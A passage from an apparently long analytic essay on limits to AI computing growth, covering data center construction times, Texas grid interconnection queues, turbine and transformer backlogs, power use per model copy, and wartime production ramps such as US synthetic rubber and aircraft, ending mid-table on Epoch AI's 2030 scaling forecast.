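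So far there has been no pause, because Colossus 2 kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* put it at 1.475 million at the end of November 2026, almost exactly on the old trend line. The plans for 2028 suggest slower growth. The largest planned site by power, Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 4.5 million in May 2028. That would be six times the record of May 2026, or growth of about 2.4x a year. Companies could still enlarge their plans for 2028, but they don't have much time left.

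### Old factories and bare fields

A data center can start running much sooner if its building already exists. xAI, now SpaceXAI, converted a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work started in April 2024 and 100,000 H100s were running by early September. For its second site, the company again started with an existing building and put up more around it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

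Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, was bare land and first began operating 16 months after clearing started, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the same interval for the Texas site. Fairwater Wisconsin took twice as long, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The table shows months from the start of visible work, with IT power in brackets.

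| Site | Kind of build | Work began | First operation | Full planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | conversion | April 2024 | 4 months (35 MW) | 15 months (340 MW) |
| Colossus 2 | conversion and new buildings | February 2025 | 8 months (239 MW) | 24 months, projected (1,531 MW) |
| Abilene | new | May 2024 | 16 months (103 MW) | 29 months, estimated (824 MW) |
| New Carlisle | new | February 2024 | 16 months (398 MW) | 49 months, projected (1,925 MW) |
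| Fairwater Wisconsin | new | July 2023 | 33 months (369 MW) | 58 months, projected (2,263 MW) |

The last column makes some sites look slower than they are, because owners keep adding to them. New Carlisle's 49-month figure includes 14 buildings that didn't appear in an air permit until May 2026. Fairwater began on 315 acres, and Microsoft has since won approval for another 1,000 acres and 15 more buildings, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Judging by the title, Microsoft doesn't regard its first building as late.

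A fairer comparison is how long sites take to reach the same size. Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt, including cooling and other overheads, about 16 months after work began, New Carlisle after about 25 and Abilene after about 29. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years for sites so far. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a full range of just over a year to about 3.6 years.

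Conversions save less time on the later phases. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's view that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts, but it took about eight months. At Colossus 1, the owner also had to redo some early work. It began replacing the original chillers with cooling towers in the autumn of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing power fell by a quarter for some weeks, until a third substation came into use.

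### What takes the time

Putting up the walls and roof takes about half of the construction time. At Shackelford, another Stargate site in Texas, clearing began in August 2025 and the first steel went up in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. By April, eight months after clearing began, workers had most of the roof on the first building.

Then workers fit out the inside, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* allows 150 days for this by default, but it can take much longer if equipment is missing. Two buildings at New Carlisle had roofs by about January 2026. Their generators and cooling equipment were still unfinished in June, and Epoch AI estimates that operation will begin in October, nine months after the roofs were in place. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows a similar delay at Lake Mariner in New York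 State. By July 2026 one building there was mostly complete but still lacked some of its backup generators, while another had a finished shell and half its rooftop coolers.

These build times leave out the time a company spends before construction on finding land, designing the site, getting permits and arranging a power supply, none of which satellite images show. A change of plan can send a project back to this stage. In January 2025 Microsoft paused the second phase at Fairwater to consider new designs (ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* quotes the company on "recent changes in technology"). Global Construction Review's *Microsoft delays further phases of AI data centre construction* reports that Microsoft expected to spend some months discussing the new plans and permits with local and state authorities. By May 2026, workers had regraded part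 of the land for a different layout with nine buildings.

### Sites that slip or disappear

Epoch AI's database is poorly suited to finding cancellations because it includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks likely. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025 2027* starts from announcements instead. Developers said that nearly 600 data centers, totaling over 30 gigawatts, would come online in 2026. SynMax now expects about 200, totaling around 10 gigawatts. By that estimate, the announcements overstated the year's new capacity by a factor of about three. SynMax has an interest in this result because it sells tracking data to people who worry about delays, and projects that miss 2026 may still open in 2027.

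Sites already under construction are much more predictable. The forecasts that Epoch AI published in June 2026 for the rest of the year can be compared with its later estimates:

| Site | June forecast (H100-equivalents) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July | reached in June |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by late June | reached in October |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 770,000 at the end of November |
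| Abilene | 1.0 million by November | reached in November |

Two were on time and two were late. The test is slightly generous, because Epoch AI inferred the dates for New Carlisle and Abilene partly from how long earlier buildings took.

Local opposition has stopped some projects. The developers of a Stargate data center in Lordstown, Ohio, said in September 2025 that it was on track to operate in 2026, Construction Dive reported. By April 2026, Epoch AI could see some cleared land but no large-scale data-center construction, and Lordstown had banned future data centers. Residents also opposed the Stargate site in Michigan, but work on the foundations went ahead.

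A cancellation by one company doesn't always reduce total capacity. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Abilene data center from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

### Does construction hold growth back?

Long build times don't cap growth as long as companies can start enough sites at once, and so far they can. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, work began on six Stargate sites with about 8 gigawatts of planned capacity.

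Construction probably wasn't the main limit in 2026. Several sites had roofed buildings that still lacked equipment, and memory makers had already sold most of their future output. Companies can also afford to pay for faster construction. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which only $12 billion goes to land, buildings and utility works. Paying 50 percent more for construction would raise the total by about 16 percent, and that may well be worth paying to keep $26 billion of computing equipment from sitting idle.

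But labor could become a limit within a few years. More than 6,000 workers a day were commuting to Abilene in September 2025, according to Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*. If builders finish SynMax's 10 gigawatts this year and double their output every year, they will be growing roughly as fast as the rated power of new AI chips has been. If each build takes two years, the 20 gigawatts due next year and the 40 due the year after must already be under construction. At Abilene's ratio of 6,000 workers to 1.2 gigawatts, those 60 gigawatts would need 300,000 workers, and construction three years later would need 2.4 million.

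This is probably an overestimate, since Abilene was in a busy phase and crews are smaller at the start and end of a job. Builders can also reduce the work on site by assembling more of the equipment in factories. But even a third of that number would require finding 700,000 more workers in three years, many of them electricians and pipefitters, who usually train for four or five years.

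## Grid queues and equipment orders for electric power

Besides electricians, a data center needs a grid connection or a power plant on the site, and either can take longer to get than the building takes to construct.

### How a large site joins the grid

The developer first files an interconnection request with the utility or grid operator, stating how much power the site needs, where, and starting when. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If the new load would overload a line or a transformer, they estimate the cost of an upgrade, and the developer decides whether to go on. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* describes a second study, which works out the physical connection and its price. The two sides sign an agreement only after this study, and the utility then starts building.

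A large site usually needs its own substation. Its transformers lower the voltage of power from long-distance lines to a level the site can distribute, and its switchgear (breakers and switches) cuts off a circuit when something goes wrong.

Each study assumes that developers further up the queue will build their projects and pay for their upgrades. When one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Grid operators have begun to study projects in groups, which reduces the effect of any single withdrawal.

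Power plants go through a separate but similar queue, with records that go back further. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests they had filed since 2000, a figure that seems to cover power plants and not data centers. In PJM, the grid that runs from Chicago to New Jersey, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of planned plants since 2020 even after signing agreements.

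### Texas and its 474 gigawatts

ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas. According to McEntush's *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (2026), an article by a technology investor, large new customers were asking ERCOT for 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 474 gigawatts by June 2026. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the June 2026 total. Their requests were about 14 times the power of all the AI data centers in the world at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts at about 30 gigawatts. ERCOT's record demand, set in July 2026, is 91 gigawatts.

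Most of the load in the queue will never exist, because a place in the queue costs so little. Developers file the same project at several sites to see which gets power first, and many have no customer yet. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs Texas's utility commission, said in June that much of the load would not come, as Kern reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026).

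Texas has tried to discourage speculative and duplicate requests in the queue through Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law covering sites of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must show control of their site, commit money and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large customers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study. For a one-gigawatt data center, that is $50 million, or about a thousandth of what the data center would cost.

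*ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) gives preliminary figures of 362 customers with 191.8 gigawatts inside Batch Zero and 373 with more than 300 gigawatts outside it. Even after filtering, the load in Batch Zero is twice the highest demand ERCOT has ever served.

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and halted approvals until the audit was finished, and ERCOT postponed Batch Zero. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not apply to sites that make all their own power, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that ERCOT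 sent more than 250 questions to 461 planned data centers.

The environmental agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported the agency's statement that the audit was complete. That statement seems to have been premature, because on December 3 KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it on December 17. Ninety-five percent of projects had replied, but only six were willing to publish their answers, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the 474 gigawatts is real.

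Politics may cause the next delay. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office in January. New York had already imposed a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

Even a data center with a grid connection can't run if the grid has no spare power. In *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast US supply from records of 40,000 generating units. They expect firm capacity, which operators can count on when demand peaks, to grow by about 15 gigawatts a year, rising to a little over 20 by 2030. They also expect 21 gigawatts of new data centers in 2026 and 84 in 2030. By their estimate, the spare capacity left after normal reserves runs out in 2027. SemiAnalysis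 sells this data to companies that profit from scarce power, but the grid operator PJM's auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of its reserve target, which supports the direction of the forecast.

Waiting for equipment causes a large part of the delay. The wait for a gas turbine has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. The wait for a step-up transformer, which raises a power plant's voltage to the level of the transmission lines, has grown by the same amount. A gas plant that once took two years to develop now takes at least four. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise data centers 500 megawatts for 2027, then move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers.

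GE Vernova, one of the main turbine makers, had a backlog of $197 billion at the end of September 2026. It aims to have at least 130 gigawatts of gas equipment under contract by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B* (2026). For comparison, Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that parts of the industry have sold their production years ahead.

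GE Vernova is also spending $9 billion to buy Trench, which makes components for high-voltage transformers and lines. The purchase itself adds no output, but Trench has a new plant in North Carolina where GE Vernova expects to start making equipment for 765-kilovolt lines in late 2027. Some of Trench's orders already run into the next decade. GE Vernova's electrification orders, which include grid equipment, fell 9 percent in the third quarter, though finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026) describes the drop as probably unimportant.

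Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add more than 20 gigawatts of each per year. Grid planners credit them with only a fraction of that, because they count the output available in the hours when power is scarcest. All solar farms in a region produce at about the same time, so adding another does little to meet evening demand. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give additional solar no credit. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover short emergencies, the remaining risk is a shortage of six or eight hours, which another four-hour battery does little to relieve.

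### Ways round the grid

A data center can instead run on its own power plant, an arrangement called "behind the meter." When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Other developers now do the same on a larger scale. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for such sites, including 20 gigawatts from the second quarter of 2026. Only about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment will be running this way by the end of 2026.

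Much of the equipment is something other than turbines, such as piston engines or fuel cells. OpenAI's Shackelford site in Texas will use more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 megawatts each. That comes to over 2.1 gigawatts for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the surplus has to cover cooling and engines that are out of service. Google plans 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. A year earlier, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 12 manufacturers with off-grid data-center orders of several hundred megawatts, and by September they counted 22.

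An on-site power plant costs around $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. It used to cost far more, because a plant without grid backup needs spare generators to match the grid's reliability. Customers now demand less reliability, and many of Meta's newer data centers aim for only 99 percent uptime, which allows more than three and a half days of outage a year.

These projects face other delays. An air permit can take a year or more. For its second Memphis site, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run without an air permit for up to 12 months as "temporary" units. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico switched to fuel cells after trouble with its permits, and then its gas pipeline ran late. Financing can also hold up a project, because lenders want developers to have a customer before they pay for equipment, but customers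 want a credible delivery date, which developers can't offer until they have paid the equipment deposits. Developers whose projects failed have begun to resell their turbines, so some of the 75 gigawatts will be installed elsewhere or not at all.

Using the existing grid at quieter times would need much less new equipment. Operators build grids to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, and in 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity was unused half the time. Mother Jones (2025) reports a Duke University finding that the US could power about 100 gigawatts of additional data centers if those centers cut their use at peaks. Varun Sivaram, who praised the result in the article, was starting a company to promote the idea. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, says AI services would be slower and less reliable at times such as a regional heat wave. A data center operator could also pause copies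 of a model and save their state until the peak has passed.

Texas already requires something like this. Its utility commission let a 760-megawatt data center take power directly from a neighboring gas plant on condition that the data center can cut its use or switch to backup within 30 minutes. Flexibility could relieve much of the pressure for a few years, but 100 gigawatts is a fixed amount, so later growth would need new plants.

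Data centers in orbit would get almost constant sunlight and wouldn't need to wait for a grid connection, but so far orbit has hosted only experiments. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. Such a filing is even weaker evidence of future capacity than a place in ERCOT's queue.

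### Electricity use against chip growth

The world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17 percent. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 945 for 2030, or growth of only 14 percent a year. Computing capacity has been growing much faster, at about 2.5x a year.

Better chips explain part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware does roughly 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year, so power needs to grow only 2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8x a year. The growth of the largest single sites implies nearly the same yearly gain in efficiency. Data centers also do a lot of work besides AI, and that work grows slowly.

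Even so, the two trends can't both last until 2030. If AI's power capacity grew 1.8x a year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach about 545 gigawatts in five years, or nearly 3,000 without efficiency gains. The IEA's projection of 945 terawatt-hours for 2030 is an average of 108 gigawatts for all data centers, 53 more than in 2025. If AI took all of that increase and ran at full power, its capacity would reach 83 gigawatts. With better chips, computing capacity could then grow about 1.7x a year, doubling roughly every 15 months. If sites drew 60 percent of their maximum power on average, the same electricity would allow computing capacity to grow about 1.8x a year.

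Other forecasts differ mainly in how long they assume the boom will last. Works in Progress cites a projection by Epoch AI and an energy research institute of 100 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2030. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI alone would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. SemiAnalysis's forecast is much higher than either, with 84 gigawatts of new US data centers in 2030 alone. The IEA's projection is therefore better read as a forecast that the boom will slow than as a limit on it.

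### Power or chips?

Many people in the industry think electricity is already the binding constraint. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every data center will be power-limited, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Live Science takes the same view in *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, as does CSIS in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. CSIS cites an estimate that data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023. Works in Progress agrees that power is the bottleneck, but argues that the country has enough electricity and blames the slow process of connecting power plants and customers to the grid.

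Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and the cost figures support this. An on-site power plant raises the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity from $38 billion to $43 billion. Doubling the price of the plant would raise the total to $48 billion, or 12 percent more. Holbrook and colleagues claim that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to models, at a gross margin of over 90 percent. That looks like a best case, but at a tenth of that revenue and the same margin, the $5 billion plant would still pay for itself in about seven months.

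Spending more can't shorten a permit review much or produce a turbine next month. But a developer who can't get a large turbine can buy hundreds of engines, fuel cells or secondhand units instead, while a chip maker that can't get an EUV machine from ASML has no other supplier. Ontiveros and colleagues think the grid is a severe constraint, but they also write that developers got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared.

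Chips look like a tighter limit than power worldwide in 2026, even though many individual sites are waiting for power. Memory is sold out well ahead, whereas if power were the tighter limit, finished chips should be piling up and memory makers should have trouble selling their output. Power could become the tighter limit in the US in 2027 and 2028, when Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid's spare capacity to be gone and most new gas plants to be unfinished. Developers would then have to turn most of their 75 gigawatts of orders into working plants, which is much harder than completing the 3 gigawatts they will have running by the end of 2026.

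### Watts per copy

The 72-chip rack provides a basis for calculating how much power one copy uses. S&P Global reports that Nvidia's Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as Blackwell. A Blackwell chip therefore draws about 1.15 kilowatts, and the 72 in a rack draw about 83 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that these chips use about 40 percent of a site's power, and the rest goes to other processors, networking, cooling and losses. The site therefore needs about 207 kilowatts per rack (83 ÷ 0.4).

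Dividing this by the number of copies of Kimi K2.6 that a rack can run gives the figures below, with the human brain at 20 watts. Every row except the last assumes 35 tokens a second.

| Kind of copy | Watts | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token context | 18 | 0.9x |
| 25,000-token context | 57 | 3x |
| 128,000 tokens, kept in memory | 260 | 13x |
| 128,000 tokens, processed afresh for each request | 690 | 35x |
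| Private weights, as many as fit in memory | 8,000 | 400x |

The first row is higher than the 10 watts given earlier for the same copy because it includes the rest of the site's power use. The throughput estimate behind it is rough, so the near match with the brain is a coincidence. A copy and a brain also don't do the same amount of work. By the earlier conversions, a copy running nonstop counts as 0.4 to 13 workers, so the short-context copy uses 1.4 to 45 watts per worker.

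Nvidia claims its Rubin systems will do ten times as much work per watt as Blackwell. If that held for this model, the short-context copy would need less than 2 watts. At the usual gain of 40 percent a year, a tenfold improvement would take almost seven years, so buyers should wait for independent measurements.

Brain emulations would need far more power than the brains they copy. Holding a network of individual neurons and their spikes in memory would take about 600 racks drawing 124 megawatts, as much power as six million brains use. An emulation that also tracked the electrical activity within each neuron would need 14,000 racks and 2.9 gigawatts, more than twice the planned capacity of the Abilene data center.

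## Historical cases of rapid industrial expansion

The growth rates given so far come from companies that watch their costs and fear a glut. In wartime, governments and manufacturers have expanded production with little regard for cost, which gives a rough idea of how much faster hardware production could grow if people wanted it badly enough.

The Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compared annual output growth before and after six sudden jumps in demand. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's figures.

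| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small "FPV" drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 30 months |
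| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out the two extremes, rubber and drones. The drone row lists growth of 1.32x a year, which looks much too slow, since they write that production of these drones, which a pilot flies by video, went from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year. The row may describe a broader market.

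Six cases, four of them from one war, are weak evidence for a general multiplier, but the growth rates after the shock are useful on their own. Even with a government paying for almost anything, none of these industries doubled its output much faster than every five months, and the fastest started from almost nothing.

### Aircraft

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, or 500 a month. From late 1940 to August 1945 they built nearly 300,000, along with more than 800,000 engines, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). In the peak month, March 1944, they built more than 9,000, so monthly output had doubled about every 11 months since 1940. Output stopped growing that spring because the factories were making more aircraft than the armed forces could use.

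The early growth in aircraft output came from sources other than car makers, who often get the credit. Output had already more than doubled by the first half of 1941, and Ford began building the most famous aircraft factory, Willow Run near Detroit, only that spring. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* dates the plant's first B-24 bombers to May 1942. Car makers did convert existing plants to make tanks and other military vehicles, but Willow Run was new.

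Willow Run took a long time to reach full speed. By 1945 it was turning out a bomber an hour, according to Baime at History.com. Its 8,685 bombers, some shipped as kits, were under 3 percent of all the military aircraft the United States built, though a four-engined bomber took much more work to build than a fighter.

Ford's main contribution was its experience of mass production. Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned* explains that aircraft makers still used workbench methods through the First World War because aircraft were delicate and needed precise assembly. Detroit's industry could also recruit large numbers of workers. Willow Run employed nearly 50,000 people at its peak, according to Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"*, and Smithsonian Magazine's *When Detroit Was the Arsenal of Democracy* reports that as many as 350,000 workers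 moved to Detroit at the start of the war.

The type of product can't fully explain how fast output grew. US tank output grew faster than US fighter output, which fits the idea that factory conversion works best when the old and new products are similar. But Soviet tank output grew more slowly than either, and the Soviet Union was fighting on its own soil.

### Synthetic rubber

Rubber is a closer parallel to chips because most of the industry had to be built from scratch. According to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026), Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from 97 percent of its natural rubber. The main synthetic substitute was made from styrene and butadiene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no existing output to divert.

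The U.S. synthetic rubber program lost its first year to politics. Planners had settled the basic design by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, thought the plants were a waste of money and cancelled them in February 1941. He later agreed to a much smaller program. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, no one had started building a butadiene plant. Officials then raised the target from 400,000 tons a year in January 1942 to 800,000 in April, according to the chronology in an earlier draft, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025).

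The first butadiene plant opened in early 1943. PSLC, a teaching site on polymers, gives the yearly output of the main synthetic rubber:

| Year | Tons | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49x |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7x |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1x |

The average growth rate of synthetic rubber output is not very informative because it depends mostly on the starting figure. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that output rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million in 1945, or 8x a year, compared with Denain and Rivière's 4.65x. Denain and Rivière also write that the industry took four years to build. It reached mass production about two years after the first large target was set in January 1942, and Jones's delay accounted for much of the rest of the four years.

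The government used two methods to make butadiene, with very different results. The method that started from alcohol was fairly simple, and other countries had already used it. Existing plants could supply much of the alcohol because officials had ordered whiskey distillers to turn over 60 percent of their capacity. *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate (Solo 1959), found that the plants that made butadiene from alcohol ran at up to 213 percent of their rated capacity and produced more than four-fifths of the 1943 supply.

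The other method started from petroleum, and the oil companies preferred it because it would be cheaper after the war. Its processes were complex and mostly untried at scale. The three largest petroleum plants didn't open until 1944, and one that used butane ran at no more than 60 percent of its rated capacity that year. The petroleum plants also competed with the aviation-fuel program for raw materials, equipment and workers. Some builders used secondhand equipment to save time, then had to shut their plants down and replace it.

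As a result, the country made 217,235 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1943, against the 596,000 that a presidential committee had called for. Lack of money didn't cause the shortfall, since the government paid about $700 million for 51 plants. The rubber program also usually had priority for scarce materials. Synthetic rubber sold for 36 cents a pound, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, while natural rubber had averaged about 10 cents in peacetime.

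Once the plants worked, other inputs ran short. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber for almost everything, and the blends took up to a third more labor to process. Field writes that the capacity of the mills that mixed them limited output for most of 1944. Labor then became the limit, followed in early 1945 by carbon black, a powder that strengthens tires. Synthetic rubber that manufacturers could not use piled up while the stock of natural rubber ran down. Solo concludes that nearly all the petroleum capacity was a waste for the war effort, because a modest addition to the alcohol plants would have matched the program's peak output.

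### Robots

Denain and Rivière use these cases to ask how fast robot makers could expand production from its 2025 level if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
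| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The trend for humanoid robots is the least reliable, because most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms have the longest record, which shows how slowly a useful machine can spread without an emergency. Denain and Rivière say yearly output was already approaching hundreds of thousands in the 1990s. If it was about 100,000 in 1995, it has doubled only every 12 years or so since. Output stayed flat for a long time until China's manufacturing boom set off new growth in the 2010s.

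Building new factories causes the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is usual, and in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Not every car plant would be available, because, as a commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* points out, people would still want cars, and would want them more as fewer were made.

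To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on a 70,000-square-foot plant where the robot maker Agility hopes to build 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume Agility will build 6,000, but it currently makes 150 to 500. Car plants produce about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for humanoids, which makes the estimate more believable.

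The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid uses six, so current output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. Hands with many motorized joints could triple the number per robot. But reducers need tolerances of micrometers, far looser than a chip's, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under a strong shock.

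They suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid robot output might be 200,000 a year. The historical multipliers then give 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their count of factories and parts gives a lower figure. They call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and say more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. The plausible range implies growth of about 2.9x to 3.7x a year, or a doubling every six to eight months. They assume human workers and managers throughout and leave out robots that build robots.

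### Would chips follow the same pattern?

The present 2.5x yearly growth in AI computing power already comes from the boom that followed ChatGPT. Multiplying it by 1.4 to 2.2, to get 3.5x to 5.5x, would therefore count much of the shock twice.

The multipliers make more sense for lithography capacity, which is growing only about 1.3x a year. They would raise that growth to between 1.8x and 2.9x a year, a doubling every 8 to 14 months. Even this is generous, because ASML is already expanding in response to AI demand. The faster growth also couldn't start until ASML had enlarged its production and chip makers had built new fabs, which takes two to three years.

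Until then, extra chips would have to come from converting existing chip production. Other factories can't switch to chips the way car factories can switch to tanks, but much of the chip industry could switch to making AI chips. AI processors used about 12 percent of advanced wafers in 2025, so using all of those wafers for AI would multiply processor output by about eight. Memory would limit growth sooner. High-bandwidth memory makes up about 20 percent of DRAM production in 2026, so converting all DRAM production to it would increase output fivefold at most, and less in practice because AI servers also need ordinary memory.

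If companies or governments completed the whole fivefold conversion in two years, the conversion alone would make output grow about 2.2x a year. If chips also improved 1.3x a year without needing more memory, growth would reach 2.9x a year. That is only a little faster than the present 2.5x, partly because present growth already relies on the same conversion. Completing the conversion would also leave almost no new chips for phones and personal computers.

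After that, the fabs would probably resemble the petroleum plants more than the alcohol plants. Fab processes are complex and slow to adjust, and the specialists who make ASML's mirrors are far harder to recruit than the workers who moved to Detroit. Solo concluded that planners in a hurry should favor simple, proven processes and heavily discount even the best experts' forecasts for complex new ones. By that standard, another TSMC plant running an established process is much less risky than Terafab, whose owners have never run a fab. Crash programs for fabs, data centers and power plants could also slow each other down, as the rubber and aviation fuel programs did.

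The best argument for expecting faster growth is how much money the chips could bring in. Once a copy of an AI model can do most of a skilled worker's job, each additional chip could bring in the equivalent of wages around the clock. Denain and Rivière make the same point about robots that replace manual workers, and think the economic shock could be far larger than any in their table. Buyers could then afford to start dozens of fabs at once, but unless governments joined in, they would lack a wartime government's power to direct industry.

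That much money could greatly increase the number of plants under construction, but it would do less to speed up the first ones. The rubber program had urgent demand, public money and priority for most materials, yet in its second year it produced little more than a third of what planners had asked for. If a chip program followed the same pattern, most of the gains from new plants would come in the third year and after.

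## Forecasts and expert surveys that combine the limits

The number of copies of digital minds that can run depends on chips, memory, buildings and power. Several forecasters have tried to combine these limits into a single projection for the next few years, usually by estimating how much growth each would allow and taking the lowest estimate.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024). It examines whether the largest training run could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, and estimates four separate ceilings on its size. For comparison, training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

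| Limit | Expected for one training run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
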